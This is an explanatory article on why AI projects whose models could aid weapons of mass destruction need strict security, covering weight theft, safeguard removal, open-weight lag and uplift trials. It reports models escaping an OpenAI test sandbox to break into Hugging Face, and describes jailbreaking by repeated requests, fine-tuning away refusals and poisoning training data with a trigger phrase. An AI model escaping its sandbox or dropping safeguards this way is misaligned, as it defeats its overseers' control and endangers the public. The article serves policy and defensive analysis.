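# Security requirements for an AI project whose systems could help make weapons of mass destruction

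## AI projects, weapons of mass destruction and why the two are discussed together

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models can answer expert questions in biology, chemistry and computer security, and some of those answers could help a person build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, reports that several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice who wanted a biological weapon. Such safeguards depend on the company keeping control of the model, because a thief who copies it can run it elsewhere without most of them. For this reason, researchers have developed a proposal since about 2017 that an AI project whose systems could help make weapons of mass destruction should guard its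 work far more strictly than an ordinary software company guards its code.

### From training run to product

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight. The weights are useless at the start of training, but the developer feeds in examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. After a huge number of repetitions, the network can write fluent prose or working programs.

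To build an AI system, staff first collect and clean the data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad general knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines this model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Finally, engineers build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and other tools. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model is a large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model, or train it further for much less than it cost to make.

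Customers use a closed model through an app or a programming interface (API). The developer's servers run the model and send back the result, so customers never receive the file containing its weights. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Companies also use their own models internally, and outsiders learn little about that use.

Developers can add safeguards at several of these points. They can remove dangerous material from the training data and, in post-training, train the model to refuse harmful requests. Filters around the model check its inputs and outputs, while account checks and monitoring help staff find and expel customers who keep making such requests. The filters and monitoring run as separate software on the developer's servers, so a stolen copy of the weights doesn't include them. The copy does retain the refusal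 training, which is stored in the weights, but further training on harmful examples can remove it. According to Bengio and colleagues, data filtering can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences that developers add later, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

AI companies may run models internally without the usual safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models without the normal guardrails because it expected them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated software environment. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of them had not gone through some of the usual training, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An intruder at OpenAI that month might have found a more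 dangerous model than any customer could buy.

### Weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks beside them

A weapon of mass destruction (WMD) is a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The usual definition dates from a 1948 United Nations commission, which also included future weapons of comparable destructive effect. Discussion of AI centres on biological weapons and, to a lesser extent, chemical ones. Making a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which advice cannot replace.

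Large cyberattacks fall outside the definition of WMD, but writers on AI often list the two together because a lack of expertise is one of the things that keep small groups from using either to do harm on a scale normally open only to states, and an AI model can supply that expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter warning of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026).

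Cyberattacks still merit separate mention because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the guardrails on closed models blocked its requests, so its staff used a Chinese model for the forensic work. Hardly anyone has a comparable lawful need for help with a chemical weapon, so the case for restricting access to that capability is simpler.

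### Misuse, theft and sabotage

Three different failures can put a model's dangerous abilities to work, and they call for different defences.

Misuse occurs when a customer asks the model for harmful help. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so because Claude runs on a closed system that Anthropic oversees.

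A project loses control of its model if an outsider breaks in and copies the weights, or the research needed to produce similar ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best available example is only a partial one, in which intruders got into the email systems of Microsoft, a leading AI company. That break-in is evidence that capable attackers can get inside such a company, but weaker evidence that they could also copy a very large file out unnoticed.

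Two common practices resemble model theft but do not involve taking the weights. In the first, criminals steal paid access. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case from Google's security researchers in which a thief used stolen API keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The models stayed on their provider's servers, and the victim could end the theft by revoking the keys. In the second, competitors copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Because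 distillation uses ordinary-looking requests, even perfect security for the weights would not prevent it. The copy acquires some of the original's abilities but may have none of its safeguards.

Sabotage means changing the model instead of copying it. For example, an intruder who can write to the training data might add material that makes the finished model stop refusing harmful requests whenever they contain a certain phrase. The developer would then serve a compromised model to its customers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cites precedents from ordinary software in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024): hackers have altered Google's source code and slipped malicious code into software updates that large technology companies relied on.

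Security here means keeping intruders and disloyal staff away from the model, mainly to prevent theft and sabotage. Safeguards such as filters are the main protection against misuse, but an intruder with enough access could also switch them off, so misuse is partly a security problem.

### How capable the systems are

A superhuman AI outperforms the best human experts, either in one field (narrowly superhuman) or in nearly all fields (generally superhuman). Chess programs have been narrowly superhuman for decades. In late 2026 the leading general-purpose models exceed experts at some tasks and fall short at others, a profile that Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". Their February survey reports that models earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. It also describes a website pop-up derailing an AI agent (a model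 equipped with tools to carry out tasks on its own).

Lists of weaknesses like these go out of date quickly. Five months later, OpenAI's models exploited a string of vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face. According to Business Standard, people familiar with the matter told reporters that the models took hours to do what would typically take a talented hacker a couple of weeks. The sources were anonymous, and working faster than one talented hacker is easier than beating the best experts, but it still takes far more skill than a model that fails at a pop-up has.

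The uneven abilities of AI models do little to reduce the risk that they could help someone make weapons. A model that surpassed every virologist would be dangerous even if it were poor at everyday tasks, and a model well short of the best virologists might still help a beginner.

### Where the idea came from

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is an early and unusually specific statement of the security requirement. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that works on making such systems safe. He wrote the document in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a "good project" would need. MIRI publicly listed the same conditions that year and said it believed no existing project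 met them all. The full text stayed private until May 2022 because the staff never produced a revision they were happy with, and they eventually released the draft almost unchanged.

Yudkowsky names six conditions: trustworthy command, research closure, strong operational security, a commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset" and sufficient resources. Research closure means being able to keep discoveries inside the project by default. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. He grades each condition from "token" upwards, and the grades for closure and operational security are concrete enough to use in assessing a real company.

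| Grade | Research closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff accept that some colleagues want secrecy; a researcher can decline to publish at moderate personal cost | Random people cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A closed group within the project keeps its work from the wider field, with the leadership's approval | Encryption and non-disclosure agreements; "Your little brother cannot steal the IP" |
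| Adequate | Everyone agrees with closure, and information goes only to those who need it | Major governments cannot steal the work unnoticed without a nonroutine effort; screening like that for a government clearance; guarded servers with no outside connection |
| Excellent | No grade given | Military or national-security grade |

According to the document, if a project with thorough screening merges with one that relies on non-disclosure agreements, security falls because unscreened people are now in the building. Yudkowsky also doubts that a project should even try for the top grade of operational security, because any body able to provide military protection could also take control, and he would not trust its command.

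Yudkowsky's reason for such strict security differs from the one in the opening paragraph. He expected a period of at least a year in which a project would have an AGI that it could not yet use safely, while anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run it at full power and destroy the world. He thought a leak to several governments would very probably end the same way, because at least one would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others. Leaked ideas would also be dangerous, because he thought they would let a rival build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. The danger in this scenario comes from the stolen system itself, not from terrorists with a pathogen. Yudkowsky presents the scenario as what he mainly expects and offers no data for it. Someone who rejects it can still accept the argument about weapons, which requires only that a person use a stolen model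 as a tool.

The 2017 text is mostly about code and ideas. RAND, an American policy research institute, shifted the focus to model weights with an interim report in 2023 and a full one in 2024. It turned a general demand for secrecy into a conventional security problem by defining five classes of attacker and a level of protection against each.

Aschenbrenner's chapter "Lock Down the Labs", in Situational Awareness, followed in 2024 and made the link to weapons explicit. He argued that if a terrorist or rogue state could steal the model, every safety layer around it would be worthless, and that any new WMD a superhuman system invented would soon spread to dozens of rogue states. He also wanted to protect "algorithmic secrets", the technical knowledge of how to train a capable model, as well as the weights. He thought protecting these secrets was more urgent, because companies were already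 developing the methods for later systems, while a stolen GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would help a rival little. His example of lax protection came from the prosecution of a Google employee who had pasted confidential AI files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him evade immediate detection.

Aschenbrenner cites a precedent from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard and his allies persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement on graphite. A German physicist got the same measurement wrong, had no published figure to check it against, and the German bomb project took a worse route. The case illustrates how much withholding a single result can matter. Nobody knows how far the Germans would have got with the correct figure, so it is harder to say whether withholding it decided the outcome, as Aschenbrenner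 suggests.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which plans for a government-scale effort, lists the theft of model weights among the crises that need a response plan in advance, along with threats of military action and attempts to seize power from within. In 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that American companies would leak key AI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but whether he was right cannot be determined from the public record, because an intelligence service that obtained them would have every reason to keep it secret.

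## The argument from dangerous capability to strict security

The case for guarding an AI project far more strictly than an ordinary software company rests on several separate claims. People who reject the conclusion usually accept some of these claims, so it helps to write them out as premises:

1. A sufficiently capable model gives real help towards a weapon of mass destruction.
2. Whoever holds the model's weights can remove the safeguards.
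3. Some of the people or states who might obtain the weights would use that help or pass it on.
4. Theft is feasible, and nobody can undo it.
5. The thief could not soon get the same help elsewhere.
6. Defences against the weapon would not be ready in time.

Therefore the developer must secure the model before it exists.

Premise 4 is the main reason for the timing in the conclusion. The weights are on the developer's machines from the first day of training, but the developer learns what the model can do only by testing it once it is at least partly trained. If the developer waits for the test results before tightening security, the weights are exposed in the meantime, and later improvements can't protect a copy that has already been stolen.

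The argument also assumes, often without its supporters saying so, that the harm strict security prevents outweighs its drawbacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI as a matter of national security, yet it counts the balance between security and productivity among the problems that no technical fix will settle. Someone could accept all six premises and still think that a particular company should spend less on guards.

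Premise 1 depends on experiments that measure uplift. If it holds, the other five premises determine how much security it justifies.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the most general form of the worry. Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it has no way of putting a ball back.

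Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could try to ban nuclear physics, but the banned physicists would try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could try to confiscate the materials, but glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom expects many cities would be lost even if the authorities reacted with extreme harshness. In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. He credits treaties for part of this, but the world was also lucky that plutonium and enriched uranium are so hard to make.

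Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

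He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes easy enough for individuals or small groups. In Type-2a, powerful actors gain an incentive to cause it, for example because whoever strikes first wins. Type-2b covers damage that builds up from the small contributions of very many people, as a more severe version of global warming would. Type-0 is an accident in which users discover a technology's hidden danger too late.

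A stolen model that helps people build weapons belongs under Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerabilities, where ease and destructiveness trade off against each other. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear device. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, although a well-resourced group would become much more dangerous. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. This is one reason discussions of AI and weapons often focus on biology.

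Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is hard to test because it concerns inventions that nobody has made, so even a long run of harmless inventions cannot refute it.

His remedy is more controversial than his diagnosis. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require real-time surveillance of everyone and much stronger global governance. A state with such powers could turn into a tyranny that nobody could remove, and heavy policing might embitter more of the people it was supposed to catch. A more practical objection is that no person or institution can move the whole world out of its default condition, so it is unclear who could act on the advice.

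The reasoning about motives is also weaker when a weapon takes a team to build. Bostrom argues that if each person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, then among billions of people somebody will want to. This works for a device that one person can make in an afternoon. For a project that takes a team a year, the risk depends on how many destructive teams can recruit, keep quiet and stay together for that long. Nobody knows that number, but it is surely much smaller than the number of destructive individuals.

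Securing an AI project mostly avoids the objections about surveillance and impracticality. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so guarding those companies does not require watching the public, and it is clear who has to act. Bostrom suggests similarly narrow measures for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. But such measures work only while the dangerous capability stays within the few guarded companies.

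### Removing the safeguards

The evidence for premise 2 comes mostly from open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one is in the same position as someone who has stolen a model's weights. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, reports in its July 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. AISI hardly needed to do this in its own tests, because DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

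The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, makes the same point about GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI adds that the point holds no matter how well the model's safeguards resist clever prompts.

Data filtering is the main exception, because removing a model's refusals does not give a thief hazardous knowledge that the model never learned. A thief could try to train the missing knowledge back in, but would first need to find the right material and judge its quality, which a group short of expertise would struggle to do. So premise 2 is close to certain for the safeguards that most companies use, but much less certain for a model trained on filtered data.

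### From the thief to the user

Some groups have been willing to use weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult active in the 1990s, and Al-Qaeda. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them.

But neither resembles the sort of organisation that could steal a file from a leading AI company. The most capable thieves are intelligence services, and their governments tend to have weapons programmes already, or can at least hire the scientists. Defending premise 3 therefore requires explaining how the model gets from somebody able to steal it to somebody who needs it.

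A government that stole the model might give it to an armed group it supports, though the government would then risk becoming a target itself. Criminals might sell it. The thief might also guard the copy badly, and someone else might steal it. An insider could instead publish the weights anonymously, and Hendrycks and colleagues list leaks by ideologically motivated staff among the difficult problems of information security. Small pariah states, which they group with terrorists as "rogue actors", might lack experts but still be able to steal a model.

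None of this gives a probability of harm, which depends heavily on the kind of theft. A system stolen by a careful major power might never reach terrorists, but one uploaded to a public website would be available to any of them.

### Copying a file and acquiring material

Premise 4 claims both that stealing the weights is feasible and that nobody can undo a theft. The first claim is inferred from break-ins at technology companies rather than from any confirmed theft of weights. The second has much stronger support.

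The theft of an AI model is harder to detect and reverse than the theft of plutonium. A stocktake can reveal that plutonium is missing. The thief has only the amount taken, has to store it somewhere, and uses it up by building a bomb. The police may also recover it. Someone who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The thief can then make any number of further copies almost for free. Even a thief who is caught and hands over a disk cannot prove that no other copy exists.

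The comparison with nuclear material still needs some care, because Hendrycks and colleagues, who use it often, compare uranium to AI chips rather than to model weights. Chips are scarce physical objects that governments can count, track and keep away from smugglers. The weights are closer to a bomb design, which states protect as secret information. On this view, a thief who has the weights but no computers is like someone who has blueprints but no uranium.

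How much the need for computers would hinder a thief depends on what the thief wants to do. In one AISI test, models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that one long attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices come from providers that share their hardware among many customers. A group running its own stolen copy would have to buy servers or rent them without attracting attention, but that would still cost very little compared with developing a leading model. A shortage of chips would hinder someone who wanted thousands of copies hacking at once much more than a small team that wanted advice from one copy.

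### How soon the same help becomes available elsewhere

Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but Bostrom notes that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Stealing a model may likewise only save the thief time, and perhaps much less time than the spies saved the Soviets, because other developers publish open-weight models.

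Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI measured only hacking ability. It gave the models 70 short tasks, which required anything from a little technical background to deep expertise, and had them attempt long attacks on simulated networks without help. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of four months earlier. In the network called "The Last Ones", where a full attack takes 32 steps, it got as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. These two results give the lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for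 the open models of January to September 2025. AISI warns that its results support no conclusion about other abilities, which include biology and chemistry.

Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 equal in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so, across 17 benchmarks. The gap was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones, and it had been growing since January 2025. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. The private figure may be too high, because testers often run open models through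 outside hosting companies whose versions may work slightly worse.

Later in 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, because American chip restrictions are hampering Chinese developers and closed developers have made their models harder to distil.

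| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall capability | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
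| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 93 and 177 days |

Direct evidence on biology is thin. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given. Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses as well as harmful ones, so these tasks were not necessarily requests for a weapon, and the model might still refuse a more blatant request. Even so, a person who wants a model that rarely refuses can download one without stealing anything or removing safeguards.

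The most serious objection to the argument is that if an equally capable open model will appear within half a year, a patient group has little reason to steal the company's model, and heavy spending on security delays misuse by only a few months.

The lag in the table may understate the benefit of security, because it measures the age of the closed model that today's best open model has just matched. How much a thief gains by stealing today's best closed model depends on how long open models will take to match it, and that could be much longer after a sudden advance. AISI describes such an advance in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded. AISI says its figures do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

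A test three months later suggests that the first open models to follow did not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a second test, which asks for working attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, the American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so those models ran roughly as they would for a thief. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies at most.

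The measured lag also starts on the day a closed model becomes public, but an intruder could steal one weeks or months before release. That time would add to the gap in the table.

Some dangerous models may never have an open equivalent. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* criticises the leading companies for keeping even their older models closed, which they do partly because they fear distillation. If every capable developer did the same, a stolen copy would stay valuable for years, but it would become less valuable if even one developer published an equivalent. In the clearest recent case, in August 2026, Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under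 a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at such work.

Z.ai's decision shows that an open developer can recognise a danger and delay a release because of it, though the delay may be short. A developer might be stricter about a model that could help with a pathogen, since defenders have much less use for such a model, but there is no public example. The Manhattan Institute wants American companies to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, in return for permission to cooperate on security without breaching antitrust law. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This scheme would produce more open models, but the evaluation would also provide a chance to stop a dangerous one.

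A further reply is that the lag partly depends on how well closed developers protect their work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an American official's accusation that Moonshot distilled a closed model, while Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies deny doing this. If such accusations are even partly right, weak protection of closed models helped the open models of 2026 arrive sooner. Better protection would then lengthen the lag, and a figure of four months, measured under the weaker protection, would understate how long the lag could be.

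Premise 5 is therefore probably false for most abilities over several years, but it is true over a period of months. That is enough to support strict security as a way to delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The case is strongest for a model that has just made a large jump in ability, or one whose equivalent nobody else is willing to publish.

### Using the delay to build defences

The value of a delay depends on how people use it, which is the subject of premise 6. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when a dangerous technology arrives and closes when protection becomes affordable. The aim would be to have that protection ready before the technology arrives.

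Some people go further and would prioritise defences over denial, which means trying to keep the ability out of dangerous hands. Training methods improve every year, making each new ability cheaper to reproduce, so secrecy can only delay its spread to many groups. Repairing flaws and stockpiling vaccines help whether the attacker stole a model, downloaded one or never used AI. Denial can also hinder defence, as Hugging Face's staff found when they investigated the July break-in.

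This case is persuasive for hacking, where a few months of delay is useful because a software company can write a fix in days and send it to most of its customers within weeks. Biological defences take longer to put in place. Hendrycks and colleagues point to screening by companies that make DNA to order, which refuse requests for known pathogens. Extending that screening to every supplier would take new rules in many countries, and vaccines and better ventilation need factories and construction. Four months of delay adds little to a defence programme that needs five years, unless that programme began long before work on the model. Bostrom also warns that some weapons may have no affordable defence, possibly including nuclear weapons. For such weapons, denial would have to last indefinitely, and the record of open-weight models gives little reason to think it could.

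So the defences that take years to build most need the time that security provides, but securing a single generation of models cannot provide enough. Security would have to hold for successive generations, and developers of open models would have to show similar restraint about the same abilities.

### An example with invented numbers

A calculation shows how the premises combine. Every number in it is invented, and none is an estimate.

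Suppose that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a certain model in a given year. If they succeed, there is a 5% chance that a group willing to use it for a weapon gets hold of it. Twelve months with the model add 2 percentage points to that group's chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths that the theft adds is then

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 a year.

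The 1,000 is the expected number of deaths from a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. In almost every year, the actual number would be zero.

Now suppose someone publishes an equally capable open model four months after the theft. From then on the group could have had the same help without the theft, so the theft adds risk for only 4 of the 12 months, and the expected deaths fall to about 333. With a lag of nine months they would be 750. If better security cut the chance of theft from 10% to 1%, it would prevent 900 expected deaths a year if no such open model appeared, and 300 if one appeared after four months. This calculation assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the year. A group that needs the full twelve months to finish its project would gain only a head start from the theft.

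| Factor | Invented value | Why it may be lower | Why it may be higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft in a given year | 10% | No confirmed theft of weights by the end of 2025 | A careful thief leaves nothing to confirm |
| A willing group gets the model | 5% | States able to steal it have reasons to keep it to themselves | An insider could publish it |
| Added chance of success | 2 points | Advice cannot replace materials and laboratory skill | Later models will give better advice |
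| Deaths | 10 million | Most attacks fail or stay small | A contagious pathogen could spread worldwide |
| Share of the year that counts | One third | Open models may catch up faster | The most dangerous models may never have an open equivalent |

Because the factors multiply, changing any one of them changes the result in proportion. Someone who thinks the model adds 0.02 points instead of 2 gets 10 expected deaths instead of 1,000, even if they accept the other factors.

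On the same numbers, the open-weight objection implies that publishing a model's weights is far more dangerous than the risk of theft. If theft is the only route, the chance that a willing group gets the model in a given year is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. Once the weights are public, any such group can download them. If one such group exists, a full year of open access gives 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,000 expected deaths, two hundred times the figure for theft. Security therefore removes a smaller share of the total danger, because open weights add a much larger danger that security does not reduce. A reader who finds 200,000 absurdly high can lower the added chance of success or the death toll, but either change weakens the case for guarding the closed model by the same proportion.

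## How much help AI gives to someone building such a weapon

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have. In the invented example, twelve months with a stolen model gave a group an uplift of 2 percentage points. Premise 1 is that the uplift is large enough to matter.

Researchers usually report uplift as a ratio, but the expected number of deaths depends on how many percentage points AI adds to the chance of success. If a group has a 5% chance without AI and a model multiplies it by 1.4, the chance rises to 7%, which is the 2-point increase in the example. If the group's unaided chance is only 0.05%, the same ratio adds 0.02 points. Nobody knows the unaided chance for a real weapon, so even a precise ratio could leave the danger uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

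The answer also depends on which tools we assume the builder already has. Trials normally measure what an AI model adds to ordinary internet access, but a thief gains only what the stolen model adds to the best open-weight one. None of the trials below measured that, and their figures probably exaggerate what a theft would add.

How much AI helps depends on who is using it and what they want to do. A novice may want to repeat something scientists have already done. A team of experts may want to finish sooner or with fewer failures. Others, expert or not, may want to make a weapon nobody has made before. A model that has memorized a great deal but has no originality could help the novice and the expert team, but would be of little use to someone trying to invent a new weapon.

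An intelligence service with its own experts would mainly gain speed or new ideas from a stolen model. The help the model gives novices becomes important if the weights spread further.

### Written tests, expert opinion and laboratory trials

The quickest way to find out what a model knows is to test it. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about laboratory virology, many with images. Experts averaged 22%, and Mythos 5 scored 56%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June.

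*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why such an exam score may not mean that AI can help a beginner in the laboratory. Experts write the exam questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words, and people learn them better by watching someone else.

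In expert red-teaming, specialists use the model to draw up a harmful plan and then rate how much it helped. Companies can do this before they release a model, and the exercise can cover parts of a weapons project that nobody could ethically carry out. But the ratings are opinions, often without a comparison group, and nobody tests the plans. The ratings can also overstate how much the model would help a beginner, because an expert may correct its mistakes almost without noticing, or understate it, because an expert may give the model no credit for explanations that a beginner would need.

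Researchers can deal with both problems by running a randomised laboratory trial, in which they watch people do the work with and without the model. The main drawback is the time it takes. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time companies had released newer models.

### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 people recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial offered them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks modelled a dual-use process in virology, using a harmless virus. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones.

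Half of the participants, 77 people chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. These models ran without the usual safety filters, so they were more like stolen models than the ones customers use. The other 76 participants could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. The staff who graded the work did not know which group it came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the study's funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

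Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the researchers had registered completion of all three in advance as their main measure. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter to AI more than doubling them.

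The researchers had expected many more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. At the low rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

The partial results lean slightly towards the AI group. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates falls just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

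Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

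The same statistical model estimates that AI makes success in the whole core sequence only 1.32 times as likely, which is less than the 1.42 for a single task. Multiplying the single-task figure, as if the tasks were independent, would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, for three tasks and 33 for ten. One likely reason the actual estimate is lower is that the tasks are not independent, since people who are good at one tend to be good at the next, with or without AI. There is also less room for improvement on a task that most people complete anyway.

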